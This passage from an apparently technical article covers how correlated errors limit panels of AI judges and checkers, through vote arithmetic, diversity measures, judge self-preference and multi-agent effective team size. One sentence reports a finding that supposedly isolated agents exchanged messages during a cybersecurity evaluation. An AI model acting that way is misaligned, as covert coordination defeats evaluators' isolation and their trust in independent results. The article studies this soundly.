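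A majority vote of three verdicts fails when at least two are wrong. In panel two, tasks 1, 2 and 4 each have exactly two wrong verdicts, so six of the panel's nine errors cause three failed votes. In panel one, five errors cause only two failed votes, on tasks 1 and 2, because the third error on task 1 doesn't change the result.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Add up the double-fault rates of the three pairs. A task with two wrong checkers appears once in this sum, and a task with three appears three times, although the vote loses each of them only once. So for three checkers

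error rate of the vote = 3 × (average double fault) − 2β.

This gives 40% − 20% = 20% for panel one and 30% − 0 = 30% for panel two. For a given double-fault rate, more shared failures improve the vote but make a perfect selector worse. A team therefore has to decide how to combine the results before it can say which panel is better.

The formula holds only for three checkers, but a team with an outcome matrix can measure the accuracy of a panel of any size by counting its votes. The team needs a diversity measure only to look for what explains that accuracy.

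### How weakly diversity predicts the vote

Researchers working on classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) ran into this problem long before language models. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten measures, including φ, Q, disagreement and double fault. One of its examples is more extreme than the two panels. Three classifiers are each right on 18 of 30 items, their average φ is −0.06, and all three are never wrong on the same item. The formula for n_eff gives 3.4, more than three independent votes, yet the majority is right on only 17 items.

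They then tested how closely the measures track a team's accuracy, or its gain over its best member. The table gives absolute rank correlations, where 1 means a measure orders the teams perfectly.

| Experiment | Correlation with accuracy or gain |
|---|---|
| Simulated teams in which all pairs are about equally dependent | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| All 563 possible teams of three that are right on 18 of 30 items | 0.51 to 0.74 |
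| 14,700 teams of three classifying breast tumours | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Teams of nine on speech sounds and artificial data | 0.08 to 0.30 on average |

The measures did well on the simulated teams because the pairs in each team were all alike, so one average described the whole team. When pairs differ, teams with the same average can have very different votes. In the tumour experiment, the gains over the best classifier were also small, which may have made them hard to predict. Kuncheva and Whitaker doubted that the measures were useful in practice for building teams, but they still recommended Q because it is easy to calculate and interpret.

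Coincident failure diversity was the best predictor across the 563 possible teams. It is the chance that another component is right when one is wrong, averaged over the tasks on which at least one component fails. It is 0.75 for both panels of checkers, so it would not have distinguished them either.

Double fault has tracked the vote's accuracy better than most diversity measures. In one of the experiments with teams of nine, its correlation with that accuracy reached −0.95, and Shipp and Kuncheva found it to be one of only two measures, out of ten, that tracked the vote reasonably well. This is partly because double fault also measures the components' own accuracy, since components that make fewer errors have fewer to share. *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* (2020) disputes the earlier finding of no clear link between common diversity measures and the vote's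 accuracy, and is more optimistic about using them to predict it.

The classifiers of 2003 were tiny by today's standards, so these correlations may not hold for language models. The counterexamples still apply because they depend only on arithmetic. The same weakness appeared in practice with Hossain and colleagues' judges, where the panel with the lowest n_eff had the most accurate vote.

### Judges that resemble the model they assess

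CAPA was designed for a different decision, choosing a judge. Many teams avoid having a model judge its own work, but Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour other models that resemble them. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The models had also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, so their similarity to each judge could be calculated.

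Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama answered 51% of the multiple-choice version correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 41%.

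If a shop runs its refund agent on one company's model and its judge on another's, the judge may therefore still favour the agent. The shop could calculate CAPA between the agent's model and each candidate judge, and choose the less similar judge when two are about equally accurate. However, the similarity is measured on multiple-choice questions and may differ on long trajectories.

Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues had found the same trend in how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, but hard questions with one tempting wrong answer might have produced it. In Goel and colleagues' preliminary check, similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests difficulty explains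 little of the trend. The newest models in their data are open models from early 2025.

### Effective team size when agents communicate

When agents read each other's answers, the number of independent opinions can shrink during the discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna, who also measured repeated samples from 13 open models, studied this with teams of up to 30 agents in a June 2026 preprint, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The Ringelmann effect is an old finding that each person contributes less as a group grows.

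They let the correlation between agents depend on the size of the team, N, as cN^(−b), where c and b are numbers fitted to the data. Putting this into the usual formula gives

effective team size = N / [1 + (N − 1)cN^(−b)].

If b is zero, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If b is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. The main results use 2^H as the effective size, where H is the entropy of the team's answers.

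Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In a debate, it read the other agents' answers before revising. In one control it saw only its own previous answer, and in another it read answers to unrelated questions. The table gives the effective size of a 30-agent team, calculated from the published values of c and b. The first three columns are for teams of Qwen2.5-7B, and the last is for teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models.

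| Test | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated text | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (multiple choice) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| GSM-Hard (numerical answers) | 1.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

On GSM-Hard, debate cut the effective team size by more than two thirds compared with revising alone. Accuracy barely differed, rising from about 10% to between 26% and 28%, a gain of 18.2 points for agents revising alone and 16.4 for debating agents. The extra variety among agents revising alone was largely different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated effective size from records of right and wrong answers, every condition on this test reached a ceiling. Entropy is easy to compute because it needs no answer key, but for the same reason it counts a new wrong answer as added diversity.

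They conclude that only mixing model families raises the ceiling, but their results are less clear. On GPQA, reading unrelated text raised the effective size slightly more than mixing families did. Mixing also looks good partly because they compare it with Qwen, whose agents agree unusually often. By the same calculation, an all-Llama team would have an effective size of 1.8 on GPQA and an all-Ministral team 1.7, so the mixed team gained nothing over them. On MMLU-Hard, the mixed team did better, with an effective size of 1.8 against at most 1.6 for those teams.

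The method is still useful for planning. The formula, fitted to teams of two, three and five agents, predicted the effective size of teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5% to 12%, depending on the model. The ordinary n_eff formula with one fixed correlation did nearly as well for Llama and Ministral. Developers can therefore use a small trial to estimate whether more agents would add new answers, then check separately whether those answers are right.

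All of this assumes the team knows which agents communicate. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. The report found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### What changing the components achieved

If components fail together too often, a team can change how it samples or prompts them, or use different components. The experiments in the next table used different measures, so their results show whether each change helped, but not which helped most.

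| Change | Measured on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 0 to 0.5 | n_eff of Kohli's nine judges | 2.18 | 2.17 |
| Reworded prompt | n_eff of the same judges | 2.18 | 2.17 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | n_eff of the same judges | 2.18 | 1.94 |
| Other models instead of repeated samples | Error correlation, Chen's six models | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Models from other companies | Error correlation, Chen's 15 models, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
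| Models from other companies | Error correlation, the same models, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| One program per language | Failures per million, vote of three | 131 | 133 |
| Comparing values instead of text | Xin's checker, agreement with people | 76% | 99% |

Changing the temperature or wording did almost nothing for judges. Replacing repeated samples with different models made a large difference, but requiring those models to come from different companies adds little more. In Chen's pool, that added benefit was 0.07 on a mix of subjects and only 0.02 on the harder MMLU-Pro. Using many providers is therefore a weak substitute for measuring which models fail together.

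In theory, giving a checker a different source of evidence is the most promising change, because it can expose an error that every model would miss in the same text. A confident closing message from the refund agent could mislead a judge that reads it, but not a program that looks up the payment in the shop's accounts. Xin's checker is the closest example, and it shows that a new method of checking can remove a whole class of errors, but the figures measure accuracy on short numerical answers. Nobody seems to have measured how the error correlation between checkers of agents changes when one of them is given different evidence.

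### What agreement without labels cannot show

Grading tasks takes the most work, but you can measure how often components agree without it. The agreement rate can set a lower limit on errors but not an upper limit, because components can agree on a wrong answer. For example, if every task has one right answer, two judges that disagree on 20% of tasks must have an average error rate of at least 10%, because at least one of them is wrong each time they disagree.

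In an example from Kuncheva and Whitaker, two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so the vote is always right. If a copy of the bad classifier replaces one of the good ones, the vote is always wrong. The pattern of agreement is the same in both teams, because two members agree on every item and the third dissents. The methods that estimate accuracy from agreement resolve this ambiguity by assuming that most verifiers are better than chance.

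A good panel can still disagree often. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent from the rest on 61% of questions, even though the majority is almost certain to be right. If a panel splits much less often than this, its members may share errors, but the questions may also have been easy or the members unequally accurate. Distinguishing these explanations requires labeled data.

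A model that reads the agents' reasoning can sometimes recover a correct answer that a majority vote would reject. In their study of reasoning trees, Yang and colleagues had a model compare the agents' arguments at the point where they diverge. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the model picked the right answer in 65% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on a set of competition problems. The agents were small Llama and Qwen models, and the researchers needed the answer key to identify these cases. Without an answer key, a team using an ensemble sees only a split vote, such as five to two, and can't tell whether the minority is right.

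### A measuring procedure

A team can measure its own panel in six steps.

1. Grade tasks like those in use. The shop should draw refund requests at random from its recent records, not from a public benchmark, and have people decide what the right outcome was. If it adds extra difficult cases to study them, it should report them separately or weight them back to their normal share.
2. Build the outcome matrix. Run every component on every task and record whether it was right. Keep the answers, the cost of each run and the exact versions of model and prompt, because right and wrong alone can't predict a plurality vote.
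3. Account for difficulty. Kohli sorted items into three levels of human disagreement and shuffled each judge's errors within each level. This kept the judges' error rates but broke any other link between them, and the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Shared difficulty, as people experience it, therefore explained little. This step helps a team decide what to change. When it estimates how the panel will perform, it should leave the effect of difficulty in, because hard requests will also arrive in use.
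4. Resample whole tasks to get intervals, as Bay and Yearick recommend for repeated attempts. Recalculate every figure for a few thousand resamples, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results.
5. Compare the panel with the best single component at equal cost, on tasks that played no part in choosing either. If nine judges cost nine cents per task, the alternative is whatever nine cents buys from one judge, such as a stronger model or a longer check.
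6. Repeat the measurement after every change of model or prompt. A new version of the agent can invalidate the figures even if the judges stay the same, as Li found when judges accepted more failed patches from more capable coding agents.

#### How many tasks to grade

Suppose a panel has no shared failure in n graded tasks. If its true co-failure rate were β, the chance of this would be (1 − β)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

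β = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If 300 tasks produce no shared failures, the upper limit on the shared failure rate is 0.99%. A shop that handles 10,000 refund requests a month could still have about 100 on which every checker fails. One shared failure in the 300 tasks raises the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000 tasks without a shared failure. Smaller samples are easy to misread. If the true rate is 1%, a team that grades 100 tasks has a 37% chance of seeing no shared failures.

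These numbers count distinct tasks, so repeated runs of the same task don't add to them. Ten runs on each of 30 requests produce 300 results but only 30 chances to find a request that every checker misjudges.

Comparing a panel with its best member can take even more graded tasks. Suppose the vote corrects 18 of the best judge's errors on 300 held-out tasks but overturns nine of its correct answers, which puts the panel ahead by nine tasks, or 3 percentage points. The standard error is √(27 − 9²/300)/300, or 1.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 points and includes zero. If the true gain is 3 points and the vote changes the outcome on 9% of tasks, the shop needs about 780 graded tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If grading that many tasks costs more than the gain is worth, the shop can reasonably keep the single judge.
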